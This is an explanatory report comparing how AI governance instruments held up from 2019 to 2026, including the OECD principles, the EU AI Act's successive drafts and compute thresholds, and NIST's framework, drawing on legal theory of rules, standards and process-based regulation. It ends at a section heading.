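# Which AI Governance Instruments Held Up and Which Became Obsolete, 2019 to 2026

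## What the instruments are and how to tell whether one has held up

AI governance instruments are texts that governments, standards bodies and companies issue to steer how people build and use AI. The term covers binding laws as well as guidelines, technical standards, public pledges and documentation practices that no court would enforce. These organizations have issued many more instruments since 2019, and have already amended many of them, postponed parts of others and withdrawn a few.

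The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a statement of principles, including that AI should be transparent, robust and accountable, and is not legally binding. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a law that sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act uses a compute threshold to determine which of these models face stricter duties. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, is a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of an AI system.

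Companies have produced instruments too. In July 2023 leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Later that year the AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's safeguard levels are modeled on the biosafety levels of microbiology laboratories. The simplest kind of instrument is the model card, a short document on a model's intended use, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019. Leading developers now tend to publish a longer system card that also reports safety tests and safeguards.

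Most of the EU dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. "High-risk" is the Act's term for systems used in listed sensitive areas or as safety parts of regulated products.

| Date | Event | Family |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OECD adopts its AI principles (22 May); researchers propose model cards | Principles; documentation |
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | Law |
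| 26 January 2023 | NIST releases version 1.0 of its framework | Risk-management framework |
| 21 July 2023 | White House announces companies' commitments | Voluntary commitments |
| 2023–2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish safety frameworks; Google DeepMind follows | Company safety frameworks |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for very large models | Executive order with a compute threshold |
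| November 2023, May 2024 | OECD revises its definition of an AI system, then the principles | Principles |
| 12 July 2024 | EU publishes the AI Act | Law with a compute threshold |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first bans apply | Law |
| 23 July 2025 | White House plan tells NIST to cut certain topics from its framework | Risk-management framework |
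| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | Law |
| July 2026 | EU postpones the high-risk rules and adds new bans | Law |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission gains power to enforce the general-purpose duties with fines | Law |
| December 2026 | OECD principles stand as revised in 2024; the Act's new bans apply from 2 December; its high-risk rules wait until December 2027 and August 2028; NIST has announced a revision | Position at the end of the period |

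### Principles, thresholds and processes

These families differ in who issues them and how binding they are. Individual instruments also differ in how they frame their demands, and this is the difference that affects how well they hold up.

A principle-based design states an aim and leaves the means open. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with driving. A rule forbids motorists to exceed 70 miles per hour on a motorway, so they know in advance what would break it. If they were instead required to drive at a reasonable speed, which is a principle, they would make the first judgement about what is reasonable, and an official would check that judgement case by case.

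In a threshold-based design, duties begin when a measured quantity passes a stated number. Unlike the number in a speed limit, which is itself the duty, a compute threshold determines only who has duties. Another part of the text has to set out what those duties are.

A process-based design requires steps such as assessing, documenting and reporting risk, without prescribing the results. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish it by when the regulator intervenes, which is while a firm is planning rather than while it is acting or after it has produced its output. Their cases include American meat and poultry plants. Under rules from 1996, each plant must identify where contamination could arise in its production line, set its own limit for each of those points, monitor it and keep records. The regulator inspects the plan and the records.

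When judging which instruments lasted, it helps to separate process-based from principle-based regulation because compliance with a process is easier to check. An inspector can establish whether a risk assessment exists by asking for it, while deciding whether a system is "safe and secure" takes much more argument. Schuett and colleagues note that some scholars treat process-based regulation as little more than another name for the principle-based kind, since both leave a firm room to decide.

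Few instruments are purely one type. The EU AI Act combines a general aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights with a numerical threshold and a process for models that pass it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The threshold allows exceptions, because the Commission can designate a model below it for the same obligations, and a provider above it can argue that its model lacks the capabilities the threshold is meant to indicate.

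Laws combined thresholds and processes before AI law existed. After the 1984 Bhopal disaster, Congress told the US workplace-safety regulator to list hazardous chemicals and impose management duties on firms using more than a specified amount of them. The specified amount is a threshold, and exceeding it triggers a process. Comparing how well thresholds and processes lasted therefore usually means comparing parts of the same text, and one part can become outdated while another works as before.

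### What the compute numbers count

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on numbers of the kind computers use for fractions, for example one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of such steps that go into making a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For each parameter and each token, about two operations go on running the text through the model and about four on working out how to adjust it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^25 operations.

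That model would be just above the AI Act's threshold for "systemic risk", its stricter class of general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need more than three centuries to do that much computation, while ten thousand would need about twelve days. The European Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

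Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses when it answers or acts. The matching rule of thumb is two operations per parameter per token, so the same model uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a thousand tokens, a tiny fraction of what its training used. But a developer can let a model work for far longer on a hard problem, and operations used to answer users do not count towards the 10^25 threshold.

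Lawmakers wanted a stand-in for capability, and training compute is attractive because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" in its guidelines, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

### Five questions

An instrument has held up if it is still in use, still covers the systems it was written to cover, and has changed through planned revisions rather than emergency fixes or repeal. The first three questions below test for this, and the other two test whether the instrument's survival has mattered to anyone.

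1. **Is it still in force or in use?** For a law this looks like a matter of record, with one trap: a law can be in force while its duties are not. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, yet most of its high-risk duties bind nobody until December 2027 at the earliest. For a voluntary text the equivalent is continued endorsement. OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions behind the principles.

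2. **Does it still reach the systems its authors had in mind?** A text can miss in either direction, by letting through systems that belong inside it or by sweeping in systems that don't. The AI Act is awkward here because its target moves. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, so the class the Act is after changes with every major release, while 10^25 stays where it is until someone changes it.

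3. **Did it change by its own planned means?** Many instruments come with a repair kit. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows the duty to amend the threshold through delegated acts, which are measures that change specified parts of an EU law without reopening the whole, when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The European Commission's *Article 112* page adds yearly reviews of the bans and of the high-risk list, with wider evaluations due in 2028, 2029 and 2031. A change made with these tools is maintenance. An emergency law to move a deadline is something else.

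4. **Do other rules still build on it?** NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) adapted its description of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 text. The AI Act's definition, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, matches the OECD's revised wording nearly phrase for phrase. Borrowing of this sort is good evidence of use, though one should look at what the borrower took. A definition can travel without the principles attached to it.

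5. **Did the people it addresses follow it?** This is the hardest to answer, since the text is no help. It takes evidence about conduct, and much of that evidence comes from the very organisations whose conduct is in question.

The OECD (2024) similarly reviewed the implementation, dissemination and continued relevance of its principles after five years. It concluded that they remained fully relevant but that some provisions needed updating. The review is useful but not independent, because the OECD wrote the principles.

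All the questions are needed because each tends to favour a particular design. According to Schuett and colleagues, principles need updating less often than rules, but compliance with them is harder to verify. Judging instruments only by whether they survived would therefore favour principles, while considering only whether compliance can be checked would favour numerical rules.

### Four ways of failing

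Technology can make an instrument obsolete while it is still in force and everyone obeys it, if the systems it was meant to cover now fall outside its terms. For example, a developer could train a model with less than 10^25 operations and get the rest of its ability from long stretches of inference. The presumption would not apply, and nobody would have broken any rule.

A government can also repeal an instrument for political reasons. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office, so the timing followed the electoral calendar rather than any development in AI. A government can instead revise an instrument without repealing it, as when the White House plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its framework.

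An instrument may also never become workable because something it depends on is never completed. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies for a set covering high-risk systems. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline in August 2025, and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Work on the others continues, so the Act is at risk of this kind of failure but has not yet reached it.

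Finally, those an instrument addresses can ignore it, even when it is in force, it fits the technology, and the means of complying exist. Voluntary pledges are the most vulnerable to this, but a law without enforcement can also be ignored.

We separate these because the way a text aged tells us much about principles, thresholds or processes as such only when technology overtook it. If an order is revoked after a change of president, that is weak evidence about whether its threshold was a good one. The boundaries are not always clear. A president can revoke an executive order alone, while repealing a statute takes a legislature, so political fragility depends partly on legal form. And a government that dislikes a rule may well cite technological change as its reason for dropping it.

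A revision is harder to interpret than a repeal. The OECD revised its principles twice within six months, and neither revision seems to show that they were failing. The November 2023 revision was unscheduled and clarified that the OECD's definition of an AI system covered systems that generate content. The May 2024 revision came out of a five-year review that the Council had ordered in 2019. The EU's 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is a more mixed case. In its preamble, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a heavier burden than expected to late standards and late national authorities, and the law postpones duties accordingly, which amounts to a rescue. But the law also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, and it ties the ban to the review of prohibited practices that the AI Act had called for from the start.

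Revisions are better judged by who started them, whether they were due, and whether they came before or after the instrument began to bind anyone than by how many there were. The timing matters most for company safety frameworks, where companies set their own limits.

A text may never need revising simply because it is vague. Under the OECD principles, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks, and it is difficult to think of an invention that would make that sentence obsolete. The OECD sensibly wanted a standard flexible enough to last, but vagueness alone can make a standard last. Its endurance counts as an achievement when someone can point to a system that changed because of the principle, or to a more exact rule that grew out of it.

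### What the evidence can show

Legal theory can only predict how each design should age, and most of its predictions come from fields older than AI. Comparing successive editions of a text shows exactly what changed, but seldom why, and never whether anyone behaved differently. Counting the models above a threshold shows how many it covers, but not whether they are the ones worth covering. Judging that requires measurements of capability against compute, which are limited because developers do not always disclose how much compute they used.

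Case histories of withdrawn rules are the best source on motives, but there are too few to support averages. Scorecards track conduct by comparing what companies promised with what they published. They can catch a missing report more easily than a careless test behind a published one. Audits of model cards assess the quality of the documents, while experiments test whether an ethics code or a model card alone changes what its readers do, at least within the experiment. Enforcement is the most direct evidence, but there is very little of it because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

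## What legal theory predicts about principles, thresholds and processes

Lawyers and economists were debating how precise a law should be long before anyone drafted one for AI. Much of the debate stems from the worry that the world will keep changing after a law is written.

### The price of a rule and the price of a standard

Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, reduced a good part of the dispute to costs. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. With a rule, officials settle the content before anyone acts. With a standard, a court or regulator settles it afterwards, case by case. (A standard in this sense is roughly a principle, and has nothing to do with the technical standards that engineers write.)

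A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because its drafters have to think through cases that may never come up. But a standard takes more work each time anyone uses it, because the firm has to guess what the regulator will accept and the regulator then has to decide. The choice between them therefore depends largely on how often people will use the law.

Some made-up numbers help. Let a rule cost 100 units to write and 1 per use, and a standard 20 to write and 5 per use. After *n* uses, the totals are

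rule: 100 + *n*

standard: 20 + 5*n*

and they are equal at *n* = 20. For a law with fewer uses than that, the standard is cheaper.

If technology changes and officials have to write a new version of the rule each year for three years, while the standard stays the same, the rule costs 300 + *n* and the break-even point rises to 280 / 4 = 70 uses. Each further rewrite would raise it by another 25.

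By this reasoning, different parts of one AI law might call for different designs. Only a few companies train the largest models, so a law aimed at them is rarely applied and has to keep up with fast change, and both favour a standard. Far more firms sell or use software for sorting job applicants, so a rule is easier to justify there.

The cost of each rewrite matters as much as the number of rewrites. If officials could update the rule for 10 units instead of 100, three years of the rule would cost 120 + *n*, and it would break even at only 25 uses. The Commission's power to amend the compute threshold by delegated act is an attempt to lower that cost. A threshold that dates quickly is therefore not necessarily a bad choice, if officials can update it at low cost and do so.

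These calculations leave out mistakes. An outdated rule that nobody rewrites costs nothing to maintain, but it keeps applying to the wrong people. Kaplow treats this as partly a matter of how detailed the law is, which he separates from when its content is decided. Officials can write a complicated rule in advance, or a court can apply a standard by looking at one simple fact. A compute threshold is a very simple rule, and some of its mistakes come from using one number where several facts matter.

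Kaplow also expects people to follow rules more closely than standards, because it is easier to find out what a rule requires. If he is right, a standard could outlast a rule but influence behavior less.

### When a required process turns into paperwork

Coglianese and Lazer offer a test for when a regulator should require firms to plan, instead of requiring results or particular equipment. If the regulator can easily measure results, it can set a target and leave the method to the firm. If firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the method. Requiring firms to plan, known as management-based regulation, suits cases where results are hard to measure, firms differ, and each firm knows its own operations better than an inspector could.

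Advanced AI seems to fit because no single test shows that a model is safe in every use, and developers change their methods from one model to the next. But these features, which rule out the alternatives, also make it hard for a regulator to tell good planning from bad.

The other difficulty is incentives, which Coglianese and Lazer illustrate with a calculation. Suppose a firm thinks an internal study has a 10% chance of finding a way to save $1 million. The firm will pay up to $100,000 for the study. Then a regulator gains the power to make firms act on what they find, and the firm sees a further 10% chance that the study will uncover a problem costing $2 million to fix. The study's expected value falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not doing it.

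A duty to act on findings therefore needs to be paired with a duty to look and an inspector who can recognise a token search. Without such an inspector, firms have reason to treat planning as a "paper exercise". Similarly, an AI developer that must delay a model if it finds a dangerous ability has a commercial reason to test less rigorously.

In American food safety, for example, the Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year. In about half of those visits, the production line it had chosen was idle, so inspectors only reviewed the paperwork. After three years, most processors still had plans that broke the rules.

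The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant at all times, but did not do obviously better. The inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan, but not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, slightly under 1% of the total, it found significant violations in 44, nearly all involving an incomplete hazard analysis.

Yet the food apparently got safer. Salmonella in the department's meat samples fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and illness from seven major food-borne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. Still, the figures are a reason not to infer from bad paperwork that a process has achieved nothing.

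Requiring firms only to make a plan may sometimes be enough. Massachusetts required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plans, and about 80% of surveyed facilities reported doing at least some of what they had planned. The state was counting on firms to find changes that also saved them money. It would be optimistic to expect firms to follow through in the same way on safety work that delays a product.

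### Principles in practice: the British experience

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, was enthusiastic about regulating by principles. It had eleven of them, including a duty to treat customers fairly, on top of several thousand pages of rules and guidance. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) presents the case that principles adapt to changing markets and are harder to evade.

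Black illustrates evasion with a rule that a firm must execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. A broker who wants more time can avoid the rule by bundling small orders into a large one, but bundling would not avoid a duty to treat customers fairly.

Principles can also cover conduct that nobody foresaw. Five Citigroup traders in London built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. They had broken no specific rule, so the FSA relied on two principles, about taking due care and controlling risk, to fine the bank £4 million and take back £9.96 million in profit.

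Black is sympathetic to the approach but finds seven paradoxes in it. General wording tends to acquire exact meanings that are not in the text. For instance, London's junior stock market had no written minimum for the share of a company that must be open to the public, but in practice the exchange used 10%. Attempts to explain a principle can also make it harder to follow. The FSA discussed fair treatment in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff searched each new one for hints.

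Freedom to choose how to comply can make firms more cautious, since they don't know what the regulator will accept. Regulators also become cautious when politicians won't support tough action. The approach relies on firms' internal compliance departments, which are often weak. It is meant to encourage an ethical culture, but it can stunt that culture by also asking firms to treat compliance as one more risk to weigh. Above all, it can build trust between regulator and firm only if some trust already exists.

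The wording of a law is also a rather poor guide to how officials will apply it. Black cites research that found the British and American accounting provisions relevant to the collapse of the energy company Enron almost identical, though British regulators had presented theirs as principles-based. In British Columbia, the securities regulator adopted the flexible methods associated with principles even though its principles-based statute never came into force.

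After the financial crisis, critics blamed principles for an overly trusting style of supervision, and the FSA relaunched its approach as "outcome based regulation". *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) notes that detailed rules had not done particularly well either, and that other regulators were adopting principles just as the FSA dropped the label. The approach had lost its reputation, which is closer to a political failure than a technological one, since no invention had made fair treatment of customers obsolete.

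Black also warns that if a regulator punishes every minor breach, firms will demand exact rules to protect themselves, and the principles will turn into a detailed rulebook. An AI regulator with new powers to fine may set off that demand before anyone knows what the exact rules should be.

### Technology neutrality and the pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law. He attributes this gap to lawmakers writing rules for current technology as though it would not change, and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower to adjust.

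One remedy is technology-neutral law, which addresses a use or a harm rather than a technique. A ban on fraud covers both forged letters and cloned voices, so legislators don't have to amend it when voice cloning arrives. Neutral wording also avoids favouring one company's engineering over another's.

Critics of technology-neutral laws object that lawmakers cannot sensibly decide how to treat inventions they have not imagined. A neutral law may cover such inventions by accident, or leave courts to make choices that the legislature never considered. Some risks come from a particular technique, and a law that does not mention that technique will be either vague or too broad. It is easy to see when a technology-specific law is outdated, which gives lawmakers a reason to revisit it.

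The AI Act has provisions of both kinds. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, approve of its original design, which defined AI systems without reference to a technique and judged them by context. They object to the compute thresholds that lawmakers added when models like those behind ChatGPT appeared. They consider a single numerical threshold a marked departure from neutrality, and argue that high training compute may be neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to be risky. For example, developers can get strong performance from less training through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

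Defenders of the threshold want to use it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. This is less demanding than measuring risk, but the objection about small models still applies, because the filter gives no one a reason to examine a model it misses.

Meyers and colleagues wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project or gave input, and both have a commercial interest in how the Act treats models. The think tank says these members are not responsible for the contents. The argument about distillation is easy enough to assess on its merits.

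Meyers and colleagues also criticize the Act's list of roles, which lawmakers wrote for a chain in which one company makes a model, another builds a system on it, and a third uses that system. They argue that real products combine several models and services, that the Act barely considers the platforms hosting large numbers of models, and that AI agents, which act on their own across changing tasks, do not fit its categories well. If they are right, the list may also become outdated, and it would be much harder to replace than a number.

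### Principles first, rules later

For the most capable AI systems, Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start by requiring developers to follow broad safety principles. Regulators and outside parties should closely monitor how developers do this, while governments urgently build up their own expertise. As everyone learns which safety practices work, the law should probably move towards specific rules, though some requirements could be rules from the beginning.

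This is close to what Kaplow's analysis of costs would suggest. Officials would have to keep rewriting a rule until good practice settles and they can write one that lasts.

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on seven stated assumptions. They assume that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's, and that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. Finally, they assume that regulators lack expertise and information, but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules from the start.

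The claim about regulators' judgement looks weakest. The meat inspectors were in the plants every day and still could not evaluate the plans. A government that adopts broad principles but puts off hiring people who understand the technology has followed only the easier half of the advice, and may end up with the trusting supervision that discredited principles-based regulation in Britain.

### Four predictions

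The theory is specific enough to be wrong about AI, and the following predictions are open to test.

Numerical thresholds should become outdated faster than the duties attached to them. Evidence against this prediction would include a threshold that still identified the intended models after several years without amendment, or a law whose definitions or duties needed repair before its thresholds did.

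Legal theory predicts that principles will keep their wording while the guidance beneath them changes. A principle that had to be rewritten because it did not cover a new technology would be evidence against this prediction.

Legal theory predicts that process duties will last only where someone competent checks them. This prediction would be less credible if companies kept doing thorough, expensive risk assessments without outside checks and acted on unwelcome results, or if closely checked companies produced assessments as empty as everyone else's.

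Finally, broad principles should give way to specific rules as safety practice matures. Years of effective enforcement under general wording would count against this prediction, as would detailed early rules that lasted. Black's account also predicts a drift towards detail, but as a result of companies' fear of fines. That explanation is better if the detail arrives when companies begin to fear fines, while safety practice is still unsettled.

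## The EU AI Act compared draft by draft, 2021 to 2026

Lawmakers rewrote the AI Act repeatedly over five years, so its drafts show which parts they had to fix as AI changed. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, made up of the member states' governments, and the elected European Parliament each adopt a position on the proposal, and negotiators then settle the differences. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months, and Council drafts are usually named after the country chairing at the time.

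The latest version of the Act dates from the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the European Union's legal database, the regulation was signed on 8 July 2026, its official date. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

| Version | Definition of AI | Bans | High-risk uses | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Software built with techniques on a list | Four practices, including social scoring by public authorities | A list in eight areas, such as hiring and policing | Absent |
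| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Keeps the list; systems must also learn, reason or model | Extends the social scoring ban to companies | Adds insurance, digital infrastructure and pollution control; drops crime analytics | Excluded |
| French draft, May 2022 | Not covered in this partial draft | Not covered | Not covered | Several high-risk requirements apply if a system may serve a high-risk use |
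| Council position, December 2022 | Machine learning and logic- or knowledge-based methods only | Close to the Slovenian draft | Two uses added to the 2021 list and three dropped; minor roles exempt | Requirements wait for a later measure |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Functional, following the OECD | Adds predictive policing, emotion recognition and face scraping | Adds elections and social media recommendations | Direct duties on "foundation models" |
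| Political deal, December 2023 | Functional | Keeps some of Parliament's bans, with exceptions for police | Combines parts of both lists | Duties in tiers, lighter for open source |
| Published law, July 2024 | Functional | Eight practices | Eight areas, with an exemption for low-risk cases | A full chapter, with codes of practice |
| Digital Omnibus, July 2026 | Unchanged | Adds non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | List unchanged; duties postponed | Duties unchanged |

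### From a list of techniques to a functional definition

The Commission's first definition of an AI system depended on the techniques used to build it. The definition covered software that used at least one technique listed in an annex and produced outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, for goals that people had set. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a Council compilation of comments from Hungary, Ireland and France, reproduces the definition. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission could update it by delegated act as technology developed. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called this a hybrid approach because it combined a broad definition with specific categories of use.

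Critics thought the definition was too broad, as Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* notes. It covered statistical methods, which include calculations people do in ordinary spreadsheets. To exclude traditional software, the Slovenian presidency added a requirement that a system work out how to reach its goals "by learning, reasoning or modelling". The presidency's draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), kept the list and required the Commission to consider every two years whether it needed changing.

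The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the governments' agreed position a year later, deleted the annex, including the statistical methods it listed. Parliament then stopped naming techniques. It adopted a definition based on what a system does and aligned it with the OECD's, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. Parliament's amendments, published by the European Union, also deleted the Commission's power to update the list. The final law followed Parliament's approach.

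The 2021 definition would still have covered ChatGPT, which runs on machine learning, because machine learning was on the list of techniques from the start. The list's weakness was that it also covered a lot of software that nobody wanted to regulate.

The Act's functional definition of an AI system has lasted well so far. Lawmakers left it unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026, although by then companies were selling AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. This supports the case for technology-neutral wording, though the Commission had to issue guidelines in February 2025 on what the definition means.

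A list of techniques has also returned in a less important role. High-risk systems sometimes need approval from an independent assessment body, and an EU annex now lists codes for the kinds of AI each body is competent to assess. The codes cover expert systems, several kinds of machine learning, generative AI, and emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The Commission can update them by delegated act. If the list becomes outdated, some assessors will have the wrong credentials, but the Act will still apply to the same systems.

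### Bans and high-risk uses

The Commission's proposal banned a few practices, set requirements for high-risk uses, required disclosure in cases such as chatbots, and left most other AI alone. Later drafts kept these tiers, and the debate was mostly about what belonged in each.

The Council wanted to protect more people from companies and give the police more freedom. It extended the ban on social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personality, from public authorities to private firms. It also banned systems that exploit people's social or economic situation. But it slightly lengthened the list of purposes for which police could use live face recognition in public.

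In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a position, by 499 votes to 28, that would have banned all police use of live face recognition. Its summary of that position, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also lists new bans on predictive policing, on scraping facial images from the internet, and on emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. The final law still lets police use live face recognition for certain purposes, and it bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education.

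The high-risk list changed similarly. The Council's 2022 position dropped deepfake detection by police, crime analytics and checks on travel documents. It added critical digital infrastructure, as well as life and health insurance. Parliament added systems meant to influence elections and the recommendation systems of major social media platforms. The final law kept the election systems but not the recommendation systems.

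Governments also worried that the list of high-risk uses would catch trivial ones. The Council's draft therefore exempted systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision, and the final law has a broader exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. Developers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, but must document their reasons.

Most of these changes reflect disagreements about policing, civil liberties and costs to business. Sorting job applicants and scoring people for credit were sensitive uses in 2021 and still are, whatever technique they use. Listing uses seems to have been a fairly durable way to write this part of the law, but the high-risk requirements have never applied, so nobody knows how well the list works in practice.

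Technology had more to do with the bans lawmakers added in 2026. The European Union cites "technological and societal developments", including the widespread use of AI to make non-consensual sexual images of people. The new bans cover systems intended to produce such images or child sexual abuse material. They also cover systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce this material, if the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. Adequacy depends partly on the state of the art, so providers will have to improve their safeguards as methods improve. This part of the ban is a standard in Kaplow's sense and should need less rewriting than a list of required filters.

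Parliament also tried to put principles into the Act directly. An article in its 2023 position asked everyone the Act covers to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles, including transparency, fairness and human oversight. The article also said the principles could be applied through other provisions without creating new obligations, so it is hard to see what they would have added. The final law does not include this article.

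### How general-purpose AI entered the text

The Commission's proposal regulated AI according to its intended purpose. The developer of a program for ranking job applicants, for example, can assess the risks of that use. The proposal did not deal with models that can write, translate and answer questions. Such models have no single purpose, and thousands of companies may build different products on them.

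The Slovenian presidency addressed the problem of general-purpose systems by excluding them from the Act's scope. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the draft's explanation that these systems have no intended purpose under the Act, so selling or using one would not by itself trigger any duty. A company that put such a system to a regulated use would become the responsible provider, even if it knew little about how the original developer had trained it.

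France reversed this in May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) justified the change as a fairer division of responsibility between developers of general-purpose systems and those who build on them. If a system might serve a high-risk use, its provider would have to manage risks, check training data, keep technical documentation, and meet requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider would also have to help companies building on the system to comply.

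Small and medium-sized firms were exempt. So was any provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

The Council's final position kept this structure but delayed the requirements until the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a measure setting out how to carry out a law. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to do so. The Council wanted time for consultation and an impact assessment, and it wanted member states to "keep the final say".

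Parliament instead placed duties on providers of foundation models, its term for large models that others adapt. These duties would apply before anyone built the model into a product. Providers of generative AI such as ChatGPT would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated, prevent illegal output and publish summaries of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note dated 28 November 2023, combined the two approaches. It proposed some duties for all providers of general-purpose models and more for those whose models posed systemic risks. The draft presumed that a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP had high-impact capabilities, a threshold ten times higher than the one in the final law.

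Negotiators also lightened the basic duties. The November draft required every provider to evaluate its model, but the final law requires this only of providers of models with systemic risk. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a later draft from the week of the deal, exempted open-source models from most duties if their weights and architecture were public, and the final law kept a version of that exemption.

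### Did ChatGPT expose an outdated law?

*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) disputes a frequent claim by critics of the EU that ChatGPT caught lawmakers by surprise and showed that their law was already out of date. Uuk says that several organisations had used the Commission's public consultation of August 2021 to point out the gap in the law, and that lawmakers had begun to fill it before ChatGPT appeared. In this account, ChatGPT made the problem politically impossible to ignore, and the legislative process adapted.

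Risto Uuk is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that lobbied on the Act and was among those that pointed out the gap in 2021. He helped shape the rules on general-purpose AI, so he has an interest in presenting them as a success. Readers can check his account against the drafts, which are public.

They support him on timing, in one respect more strongly than he claims. He places the Council's position around the time ChatGPT was becoming famous, but the governments' ambassadors had agreed the text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and sent it to ministers unchanged. France had proposed duties for general-purpose systems six months earlier, and the definition in its proposal already mentioned question answering and audio and video generation.

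Uuk is more generous about how lawmakers first responded. He describes the Slovenian draft as suggesting that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, though the treatment it proposed was an exemption.

The Council's 2022 position also differed considerably from the final law. Its requirements still depended on whether someone might use a system for a purpose on the high-risk list. OpenAI could have avoided them by ruling out those purposes in good faith, and a model's ability to help with a cyberattack would not have triggered them. The duties on models regardless of use, the systemic-risk tier and central enforcement by a new AI Office all came after ChatGPT's release.

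So the critics are right that new technology overtook the original design, but wrong to say that ChatGPT revealed this. They also overlook that the Act was not yet law. Lawmakers could rewrite the draft fairly freely because no company had built a compliance programme around it. The Act's history is therefore only weak evidence that the EU could adapt as well to a similar surprise now, when it would have to amend a law in force.

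This history also counts against the prediction that thresholds become outdated before the duties attached to them. Lawmakers had to rebuild the Act's treatment of general-purpose AI before the Act had a compute threshold. In 2026 they amended the definition of a "safety component" and postponed many duties but left the threshold unchanged, which may or may not have been the right decision.

### Why the details went into a Code of Practice

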